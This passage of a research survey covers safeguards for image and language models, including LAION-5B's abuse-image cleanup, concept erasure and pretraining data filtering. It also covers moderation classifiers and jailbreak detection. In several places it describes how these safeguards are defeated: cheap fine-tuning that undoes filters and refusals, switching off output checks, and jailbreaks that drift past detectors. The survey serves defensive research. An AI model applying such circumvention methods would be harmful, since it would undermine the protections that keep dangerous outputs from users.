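Some users objected on principle. The Decoder quotes a moderator of one user community who argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing anything. Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, replied that no critic could explain why a company should publish a model that had learned from both sexual images and images of children. He added that users could train the model further on sexual content. This answered the complaint about artistic freedom, but it also meant that the filter made sexual images harder to produce, not impossible. Fortune (2022) called the restrictions controversial but praised the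 new version's picture quality.

Other users had trouble with ordinary pictures of people. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports that images of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes had improved, but that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". This is unsurprising given the low threshold. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.1 discards a picture that has an 85% chance of being harmless, and pictures of people are the most likely to get uncertain scores. OpenAI's filters had a narrower effect, making women rarer in the training data.

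Stability AI released version 2.1 on December 7. It trained the existing model for another 55,000 steps on data filtered at the old threshold and then for 155,000 steps at a threshold of 0.98, according to Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a page in its model catalogue. The original training had taken about 1.7 million steps. Stability AI said the new filter still removed adult content and produced fewer false positives, but it didn't publish error rates or say how many people it had restored to the dataset.

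A data filter is usually the slowest safeguard to change, but this repair took only weeks because Stability AI was loosening the filter. A model can learn from additional images in a short round of further training, whereas tightening a filter requires training a new model or removing what the old one learned. OpenAI had relied on the same difference when it chose to remove too much data.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) introduced a way of steering a model away from unwanted content while it generates an image. In its tests, steering an unfiltered model (version 1.4) reduced inappropriate images more than version 2.0's strict data filter did alone, and combining the two worked best. The comparison puts the filter at some disadvantage, because the test prompts, known as I2P, also cover subjects such as violence and self-harm, which a filter for sexual images was never meant to remove.

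Later open models have not consistently produced less nudity. Nguyen and Patel (2025), in *CGCE*, gave several models the same I2P prompts and counted the images in which a detector found nudity. The rate was 36.4% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 31.9% for Stable Diffusion 3, 35.2% for Infinity-2B and 38.6% for FLUX.1-dev. These rates don't show which data filters the developers used. Thiel said in 2023 that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had improved but that their makers had become less open about the training. The makers of the MONET dataset were still filtering strictly in 2026.

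### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B lists about 5.85 billion links to online images, with captions, but doesn't contain the images. Developers download them from the links to train their models. LAION, a German nonprofit, built the dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with funding from Stability AI. LAION tried to filter out illegal material using keywords and a classifier.

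In September 2023 Thiel began looking for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the dataset, after an outsider reported suspicious entries. Searching for such images by eye would have been illegal, so he relied mainly on hashes, short codes that identify an image. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images. A cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy, while a perceptual hash can also match a slightly altered one.

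Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, used several methods to find such material in the dataset. He first sent links to the entries that LAION's classifier had rated as most likely unsafe to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hashing service. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view the images, checked the matches and removed errors. He then searched the dataset for entries similar to the confirmed ones, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA. To find images that might not be on any list yet, he used a classifier from Thorn, a child safety nonprofit, and sent the highest-scoring links to the Canadian centre. Finally, he compared exact hashes already in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

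He found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. He had examined more than 32 million entries and thought the count was probably "a significant undercount" (The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023)). Those entries were only about half a percent of the dataset, but he had chosen them because they were the most likely to be illegal. About 30% of the links he checked no longer worked. He told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

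Even 5,000 images would be fewer than one in a million. A model that has learned about children and about sex can combine the two, so Thiel did not argue that these images explained why Stable Diffusion could produce abuse images. He thought they probably still had some influence, and worried that identical copies of a picture could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. Fixing the problem therefore required both removing the illegal links and not including both sexual images and images of children in the same training set.

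LAION withdrew its datasets on December 19, 2023, the day before Thiel published his report, and called the withdrawal temporary (LAION, 2023). It later complained that it had learned of the problem from journalists one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. Security researchers usually warn the affected organisation first so that it can act before the problem becomes public.

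### How LAION cleaned the dataset

Deleting the links was difficult because people had copies of the old dataset. If only the illegal links had been removed, anyone who compared the two versions could have got a list of links to abuse images. Thiel said this problem had made him less optimistic as the work went on.

LAION deleted tens of millions of other entries at the same time so that the few illegal links would be hard to identify. It released the result, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and the Canadian centre supplied 16.2 million hashes of images and links, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared these with hashes it had computed for the images in its dataset in early 2023, originally to detect tampering. It could therefore remove a link without opening it, even if the image had since disappeared from the web.

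LAION (2024) reports 1,129 matches from the Canadian list, 18 from the British one and 1,714 from Thiel's. Many overlapped, leaving 2,236 distinct links, including the 1,008 validated ones. LAION also removed links from a list of 399 that Human Rights Watch had reported as potentially exposing children's private information.

LAION then released two versions. For the first, it removed entries that scored above 0.95 on its classifier and had suspicious words in the text, about 65 million entries, or 1.1% of the original dataset. For the second, it removed everything that scored above 0.45, which was 176 million entries, or 3%, including most of the pornography. LAION chose the 0.95 threshold because most of the matched images scored above 0.99. But Thiel had also supplied hashes for 92 images that scored below 0.95, so a classifier alone was not enough.

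LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on links to suspected abuse images known to its partners in July 2024, since many of the links were probably dead. The bound covers only known images, because the partners' lists cannot contain images that nobody has reported and exact hashes miss resized or cropped copies. The new dataset is an improvement because it is free of known illegal links, but nobody has shown that it is free of all illegal links.

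LAION also could not make anyone switch to the new version. It urged laboratories to adopt that version or use it to clean their own copies. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* had already noted that open datasets are hard to clean or withdraw when no central authority holds the data.

### The models that had already learned from it

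Deleting links from the index did not change models already trained on the old data, because training had already turned the images into weights. Thiel thought that most of the harm lay in these models, especially Stable Diffusion 1.5, and estimated that people had built thousands of other models on it. In the months before his report, he had seen at least five cases in which someone seemed to have used such a model to make explicit images of schoolchildren.

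*Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) quotes Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian centre: "We can't take that back." Stability AI replied that it had not released that version and that it hosted only filtered ones.

Websites could still stop offering the old model, as Thiel recommended. The New York company Runway removed it from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, on August 29, 2024, eight months after the Stanford report and a day before LAION released its cleaned dataset. Days earlier, a Berkeley researcher had asked Runway why the model was still available, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of unmaintained research models. Removing a download makes a model harder to find, but existing copies still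 work. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn had suggested that platforms share hashes of misused models, as they do with abuse images, so that every site could recognise them, but she said in December 2023 that nobody was doing this.

Thiel pointed out that he could audit LAION-5B only because LAION had published it, and he suspected that closed models had similar problems to varying degrees. In his view, the advantage of a closed model is that its owner can add checks later.

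### Concept erasure

Developers can also edit a model's weights before publishing them. Concept erasure changes a trained image model so that it no longer produces certain content, such as nudity, guns or the style of a particular painter. This takes far less computing time than retraining on filtered data. Kumar and colleagues needed about 72 GPU hours to edit Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Stability AI puts the training of the first version at 200,000 hours.

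Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by a prediction of what the noise looks like. The prompt shifts that prediction. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, use a common approach, which trains the model to shift the other way when the prompt mentions the unwanted concept:

target = *p*₀ − λ(*p*c − *p*₀)

Here *p*₀ is the original model's prediction without a prompt, *p*c is its prediction for the concept, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The difference in brackets is what the concept adds to the picture, so subtracting it steers the model away from the concept.

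Kumar and colleagues used rewards instead. They had the model generate several images for each prompt, scored how well each matched the prompt, and trained the model to favour the higher-scoring images. If the prompt was unsafe, they first shifted its numerical representation in a direction that separates safe descriptions from unsafe ones, so that a clothed figure scored higher than the nude one requested.

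On the I2P prompts, the share of images that a classifier judged inappropriate fell from 48.9% to 18.1%, and the number of exposed body parts detected fell from 646 to 31. Another variant reached 15 detections, but 33.4% of its images were inappropriate. (Kumar and colleagues quote 15 and 18.1% together in their summary, although no single variant achieved both.)

The edited model doesn't flag anything, so it has no false positive rate, and any harm to legitimate users appears in the images it generates. Its overall accuracy in following prompts about the number, colour and position of objects rose from 42.1% to 47.8%, partly because its training included similar prompts. Only counting got worse, falling slightly from 31.6% to 30.0%. Its score on FID, which measures how far generated images differ statistically from real photographs, worsened from 37.4 to 52.3. Kumar and colleagues attribute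 this to training on synthetic images and don't consider FID a direct measure of visual quality.

Nguyen and Patel's method, CGCE, leaves the model's weights unchanged. They trained a small classifier on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with the two prompts in each pair differing only in whether they included a request for nudity. When the classifier detects nudity in a prompt, the system adjusts the prompt's numerical representation until the classifier no longer detects it, and the model then generates the image. They compared CGCE with two methods that edit the weights, ESD from 2023 and STEREO from 2025. All the figures are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a lower FID is better.

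| Method | Nudity on I2P prompts | Nudity on prompts designed to defeat erasure | FID on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 97.2% | 16.8 |
| ESD | 8.6% | 73.9% | 16.0 |
| STEREO | 0.8% | 28.2% | 18.0 |
| CGCE | 4.6% | 27.5% | 16.1 |

The classifier wrongly flagged 7.2% of harmless photo captions with Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, which turns words into numbers, and 11.3% with the encoder that Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use. Those rates would be far too high for a system that refused flagged requests, but this one only alters the prompt. Average image quality hardly changed, although an average over 30,000 images could hide damage to a few kinds of picture.

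Edits to the weights have generally not lasted, because later training can weaken or even reverse them, sometimes when that training is unrelated to the erased concept. CGCE leaves the weights unchanged, but someone running the model on their own computer can omit it, as they can the Safety Checker.

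## Removing hazardous knowledge from the training data of language models

People who run an open image model on their own computers can switch off its output filter, and later training often undoes edits to its weights. Developers of language models face the same difficulty with knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They can train a model to refuse to share such knowledge, but anyone who has the weights can usually reverse this with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on text they choose). Several research groups have therefore tested filtering such knowledge out of the training data instead.

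### How a text filter works

Training sets for language models contain hundreds of millions of documents, and running a good classifier on all of them would take a lot of compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a test that needs little compute to decide which documents to check more closely. They targeted biology that is relevant to weapons but not dangerous in itself, which made it safe to study.

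A language model first listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple text search then checked every training document for these terms and let through those with fewer than two, about 92% of the total. A small language model, trained as a classifier on 198,184 labelled examples, scored how likely each remaining document was to be hazardous, and the filter removed those that scored above a threshold.

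The classifier is necessary because the key terms also appear in harmless documents, such as a hospital leaflet about washing hands that mentions pathogens. In the data for the final phase of training, the text search alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%, because it cleared nearly half of the documents the search had flagged. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

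A filter with a low threshold misses fewer hazardous documents, but it also discards useful ones, which may make the model worse at biology for every user. O'Brien and colleagues still preferred to remove too much rather than too little, as OpenAI had with DALL·E 2.

### Effects on hazardous and general knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Each learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. They tested the models on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge.

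The biology questions in WMDP were easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a second version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they showed no apparent loss outside biology on general tests.

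On the multiple-choice version, filtering worked less well than circuit breaking, a form of model refinement that scrambles how a model processes hazardous text. So filtering isn't clearly better at hiding knowledge from someone who only asks questions, but it does have an advantage when someone alters the model.

Anthropic's experiment covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of detecting hazardous documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written policy to apply, did best with an F1 score of 0.96, but it cost too much to run on the whole training set. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, reached 0.94.

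Chen and colleagues tried combining the two classifiers, with the small model scanning every document and Claude checking the ones it flagged. But a model trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that their classifier tests were misleading, because a language model had written the test documents and real training documents look different. They used the small classifier alone instead.

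At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, filtering reduced accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 percentage points above random guessing, and the filter removed 2.9 of those points. They found no significant drop in science, code, prose or mathematics. The result is modest, since the model kept two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The unfiltered model's score was also low, so the experiment can't show how well the filter would work on a more capable model.

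### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A long, useful document may contain one hazardous paragraph, but a document filter has to keep or discard the whole document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the tokens related to the unwanted knowledge. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related field.

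Labelling single tokens by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an existing language model's internal states into features people can interpret. They found 600 features that responded to medical subjects and labelled a token as medical if at least two of these responded strongly, or if one responded and a neighbouring token was already labelled medical. They then trained a smaller classifier on these labels. It uses the text on both sides of a token to distinguish, for example, a "virus" that causes disease from one that is malicious software.

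Two ways of using the labels were tried. In the first, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the second, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the original.

Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters, filtering between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology than document filtering. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders in place of filtered tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The model trained with document filtering matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

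When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, even a small increase in labeling errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more tokens and training a larger model, which can learn the useful material from what remains. However, heavy filtering made the models somewhat worse at everything.

A model's size could also make filtering less effective. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026), sufficiently large models extracted useful information even from very noisy web data. Mohri studied filters for quality, not safety, but a model that learns well from noisy data might also learn from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unresolved question. In experiments on models with up to 5 billion parameters, filtering has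 so far become more effective with size, but the largest commercial models may behave differently.

### How much fine-tuning it takes to undo a filter

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected only by refinement. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company might adapt a model to its own documents. This quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the hazardous subjects.

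A model that resists ten times as much fine-tuning can still be cheap to attack. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues anticipated this objection and argue that the bottleneck may be suitable text rather than computing, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Their argument is plausible for specialist knowledge that few people have written down, but it fails when the missing material is easy to find.

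Protein models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and researchers use them to predict how mutations affect a protein. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly changed their performance on others. However, most of the missing sequences are public, and fine-tuning on them restored the lost performance for under $80. The cost rose with model size.

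Some researchers have combined filtering with other methods. O'Brien and colleagues added documents containing false biology to the training data, but this often raised their filtered models' scores. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success by training the model to get worse at the unwanted subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered data, they took one step that made the model less able to predict some of the medical documents they had removed.

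The table shows their results for models with about 1 billion parameters. A rise in loss means the model has become worse at predicting correct answers. The last column shows how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. RMU is a method meant to remove knowledge from a finished model.

| Method | Rise in loss, medical questions | Rise in loss, biology questions | Tokens needed to catch up |
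|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

DETER required about 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering, but this was still only 2.09 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the amount in the model's training data. Token filtering did little better than document filtering here, despite the factor of 7,000 that Rathi and Radford report. Their figure measures the model's lack of knowledge at the end of training, and a model with very little knowledge of a subject can still learn it quickly.

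These token counts are also far lower than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps partly because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose. A model may learn to do this before it can answer questions correctly.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could answer questions when a user or a search tool supplied the missing facts. They prepared 1,000 questions and gave the models a paper's abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models answered well, but circuit breaking prevented this, so the two safeguards complement each other. No combination of safeguards, however, withstood both fine-tuning and an abstract containing the answer.

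O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage gains little from having a model repeat it. This argument is weaker for a model that works as an agent, since it could search for dozens of papers, combine them and help when an experiment fails. Rathi and Radford point out that a model working on an unfamiliar subject would have to reason about it at length, which would give classifiers more text in which to detect misuse. Filtering could therefore make the other safeguards on a hosted model more effective.

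### Keeping useful science

Filtering out medical text also made the models somewhat worse at biology, as the table shows. A filter for weapons knowledge could similarly make a model less useful to people who develop vaccines. The problem may be worse in computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

One solution is to give trusted users a different model. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so a developer could add the missing material back without retraining from scratch. They argue that adding it back would still be expensive for an attacker, although the low cost of fine-tuning in the later experiments makes that doubtful for small models.

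*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes adding small modules to the main network, one for each sensitive subject, instead of training separate models. During training, text about virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared parts of the network, so much of the specialist knowledge ends up in the module. The developer can leave the module on for a vaccine laboratory and remove it for everyone else.

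In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject from the training data. One training run replaced five, which cut the compute needed to a fifth. Restoring the removed knowledge through fine-tuning was also about as hard as in filtered models, though the researchers tested this with only about half a million tokens.

### Whether some bad data helps

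Another objection is that a model may need to know what harmful text looks like in order to avoid it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum with a lot of abusive content. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives the models' toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

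| Safeguard added after training | Clean data only | With 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Steering shifts the model's internal states away from toxicity while the model generates text. It works better when the model represents toxicity distinctly from other concepts, which the toxic data helped it do. Strong steering made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but weak steering had little effect on this. Steering gave the best results with about 10% toxic data, and larger amounts made the steered models more toxic again.

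These findings are good evidence against removing all toxic text from the training data of a model that its developer will refine and host. They apply less to an open-weight release, because a user can leave out the steering and would then have a more toxic model than one trained on clean data.

They also don't show that a model should learn how to make weapons. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that toxicity is a tendency, which a model can pick up from many kinds of text, whereas technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents. A filter can therefore remove technical knowledge more completely than it can remove rudeness. This distinction is still a hypothesis, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

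Rathi and Radford tested the objection more directly by training their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions, so it could apparently recognise a subject it had never learned. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Document filtering, the more common method, may therefore make refusals harder to teach even when the unwanted material is knowledge.

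### What developers filter, and what they can learn from a launched model

According to *gpt-oss*, the system card for a family of open-weight models, OpenAI removed harmful content from the training data, especially hazardous biological knowledge, and reused filters it had built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI roughly halved the data it used from several biology datasets. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal data from the training data of a newer language model, and leaves detectors for specific harms to future training data.

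Stella Biderman of the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the large companies "don't really tell you anything" about their filtering. *Open Technical Problems* notes that model cards often omit how much data a developer removed. Outsiders need both that figure and a comparison with an unfiltered model to tell whether a commercial filter works.

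Developers can use what they learn from a launched model to improve the filter for the next model's training data. If reviewers find a hazardous subject that the company's policy overlooked, the developer can write a new policy and label examples to repair the live classifier, then reuse both to build the filter. The live classifier has to cover the subject until the next model is ready. Developers can also examine the harmless requests that the classifier blocked to identify legitimate science that a filter might discard.

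Anthropic already had much of what this requires, since Chen and colleagues built their filter with the method used for the company's classifiers that block weapons questions at run time. They don't describe using flagged conversations from live products. Their attempt to combine two classifiers failed, which suggests that a developer should test any such filter by training small models on the filtered data, since good scores on sample documents may not carry over to real ones.

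## OpenAI's moderation classifier: learning from live traffic

A team can't use a better dataset filter until it trains the next model, but it can retrain a safety classifier as soon as people have labelled new examples. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes a classifier that OpenAI kept improving with text from its own products. OpenAI also offers the classifier free to other developers through its Moderation API, which scores the text they send.

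### Finding rare violations

OpenAI first wrote a policy with five categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The classifier gives separate scores for three severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hateful content that threatens violence, and extremely graphic violence. The policy also describes harmless text that resembles a violation, such as sex education or commentary that quotes hate speech. These finer distinctions reduced disagreement among the people who labelled the examples.

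Public datasets were a poor substitute for production traffic. They mostly contained short texts from sites such as Twitter and Wikipedia, while OpenAI's users often sent long prompts. But violations were so rare in production traffic that a random sample of 2,000 texts would probably contain no hateful threats.

OpenAI therefore used active learning, as it had for DALL·E 2's image filters. It took a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information, and scored every text with the current classifier. For labelling, it then chose some texts at random, some that had scored above a threshold, and some that had scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. The randomly chosen texts can reveal violations that the classifier confidently scores as safe.

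To test the method, Markov and colleagues trained a classifier on 6,000 labelled public examples and improved it over three rounds. In each round they scored 500,000 production texts and picked about 2,000 for labelling. They ran this process once with active learning and once with random sampling.

| Category | Share of random sample | Share of active learning sample | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
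| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 |

About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning broke some part of the policy, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Training on the actively chosen texts also improved the classifier more in every category. These ratios show how much labelling effort the method saves, but the paper does not report what share of violations the classifier caught in live use.

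### Checking the labels

Labellers made mistakes, and a simple accuracy check would have missed most of them. Someone who marked everything as safe would still be right about more than 96% of a random sample. For each category, OpenAI's auditors instead checked 10 texts that a labeller had marked as violating and 10 that the classifier rated as probably violating. The first group revealed false alarms and the second revealed missed violations. Regular meetings about disputed cases led to clearer labelling instructions.

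OpenAI also used classifiers to look for wrong labels. It split the training data in half, trained a classifier on each half, and used each classifier to score the other half. If a classifier's prediction didn't match the label, OpenAI flagged the text. Auditors checked a sample of the flagged texts, and if more than 30% of the sample had the wrong label, people relabelled all the flagged texts.

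Before each release, testers looked for errors that had not shown up in the test data. For example, they found that the classifier gave high hate scores to text containing a "#", probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets.

### Synthetic text and real traffic

For categories with almost no real examples, OpenAI had GPT-3 write some. Early versions of the classifier had also confidently classified the phrase "black women." as hateful. To correct this bias, OpenAI used templates to generate insulting sentences about both groups of people and objects such as a black blanket, and labelled only the sentences about people as hateful. The classifier could then learn that neither an insult nor the name of a group was enough by itself to make a sentence hateful. This reduced the bias but did not remove it.

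The table shows how much each kind of data helped. The scores are for production traffic and combine recall with precision (the share of flags that are right) across all thresholds. A perfect score is 1.

| Category | About 90,000 public examples | With 69,000 synthetic examples added | With 60,000 production examples also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Hateful content | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
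| Self-harm | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Graphic violence | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

Real traffic helped far more than synthetic text did, even for hateful content, which the templates targeted. In another test, Markov and colleagues generated twice as much synthetic text as they had labelled data and used it without checking the labels by hand, which made the classifier worse.

### What replaced the 2022 classifier

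In September 2024 OpenAI introduced a new moderation model based on GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the model can also check images for some categories, and it added two categories for advice on committing crimes. Only about 5% of the 2022 classifier's training examples were in a language other than English. The new model did better than its predecessor in 98% of the 40 languages tested. OpenAI shut down the older text-only models on October 27, 2025, six months after warning developers, according to its *Deprecations* page.

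OpenAI kept using this training method after it replaced the classifier. Its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the same cycle of real traffic with identifying details removed, active learning, expert labelling and synthetic data.

The document also gives scores on the public test set that OpenAI released in 2022. The new classifier scored higher than the original on harassment (0.83, up from 0.62) and graphic violence (0.82, up from 0.61). Its score hardly changed on hateful content (0.79, down from 0.80) and fell slightly on sexual content (0.95, down from 0.97). Small differences mean little here because OpenAI has changed parts of its policy since people labelled the test set.

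An upgrade can also disrupt products that rely on the classifier, because a threshold that a developer chose for the old scores may not work well with the new ones. In 2024 OpenAI said that scores would be much more consistent across future models, but it still warns in its developer guide that custom policies based on the scores may need recalibrating.

### Why a fixed classifier gets worse

A classifier that nobody updates can get worse because the traffic changes, for example when a product spreads to countries whose languages were rare in the training data. The policy can change too. A classifier trained before OpenAI added its categories for criminal advice had no labels to learn them from.

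People also look for new ways around the safeguards. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that as developers train their models to resist known jailbreaks, those that still work are less and less like the ones in the classifier's training data.

To keep a detector up to date, developers could have people label new examples every week, but this is expensive. *JailbreaksOverTime* proposes training a detector on human labels once and then retraining it regularly on the labels it assigns to new traffic. In the experiments, the detector did not reinforce its own mistakes, because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for it to keep up. A sudden change would be harder to handle, because a detector that confidently labeled a new kind of jailbreak as harmless would then be retrained on that error.

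### Retraining from a single example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a classifier could adapt to a sudden change. The researchers took six known families of jailbreak and assumed the developer had seen one successful example of each. They had a language model write about 1,000 imitations per family, aimed at other harmful requests. They then used these imitations and harmless prompts to retrain Llama Guard 2, an open-weight classifier that checked prompts before they reached the chatbot.

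Across three chatbot models, retraining cut the success rate of further attacks from the same families by an average of 99.6%, and that of variants the classifier had not seen by 93.6%. Without the imitations, about 12% of attacks across both groups still succeeded after retraining, compared with about 1.3% when the researchers used all of them.

Peng and colleagues also tried blocking prompts that matched certain text patterns. This worked well against familiar attacks but much less well against the variants, so a quick rule like this is better as a temporary measure.

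The retrained classifier refused only slightly more of the harmless prompts from WildChat than before. That result may be too favourable, since the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat. The researchers had also fixed the variants in advance, whereas real attackers could study the new classifier and adapt to it.

Rapid response also depends on the developer noticing the first successful attack. The experiment assumed that a later check would reveal it. Relying on a later check is reasonable for harms that build up over many conversations, but Peng and colleagues warn that it may not be enough when a single answer could cause serious damage.

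### Correcting a classifier without retraining it

Retraining can also make a classifier block more harmless content, so Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tried to correct a classifier's verdicts without changing the classifier. Small detectors called probes read the classifier's internal states and estimate the probability that its verdict conflicts with a written policy. If a conflict is more likely than not, the system reverses the verdict.

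They trained one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones. A wrong "safe" verdict is a missed violation and a wrong "unsafe" verdict is a false positive, so the signs of error may differ between the two. Two probes outperformed a single probe in all 60 comparisons.

The probes still need labelled examples, thousands of them in this experiment. Sandoval and Topcu tested three classifiers on two public collections of prompts and responses, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. A language model, GPT-5-Nano, labelled the examples using the written policy, and its labels matched human labels about 92% of the time on one collection and 93% on the other.

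| Classifier | Dataset | Missed unsafe items caught | Harmless items blocked before | Harmless items blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | PKU-SafeRLHF | 81% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 70% | 4.9% | 8.0% |
| WildGuard | PKU-SafeRLHF | 38% | 12.0% | 6.7% |
| Beaver | WildGuardMix | 55% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | WildGuardMix | 35% | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| WildGuard | WildGuardMix | 29% | 3.8% | 2.6% |

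The best result, 81%, came with almost five times as many harmless items blocked. The results in the third row and the last two are in some ways more impressive, because the system caught more violations while blocking fewer harmless items.

When Sandoval and Topcu scored the same verdicts against human labels, agreement rose in four of the six cases and fell in two. For WildGuard on WildGuardMix, it fell from 98.7% to 95.7%. The corrections move a classifier towards GPT-5-Nano's interpretation of the policy, including any mistakes.

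The probes can also warn of a change in traffic without any new labels, because doubtful-looking verdicts become more common. The researchers simulated such changes by gradually adding one unfamiliar kind of content at a time to recorded traffic checked by Llama Guard 3. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new content had reached 11.5% of traffic. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no change. All violations together made up only 3.4% of OpenAI's random sample in 2022, so a rare new harm might never trigger such an alarm.

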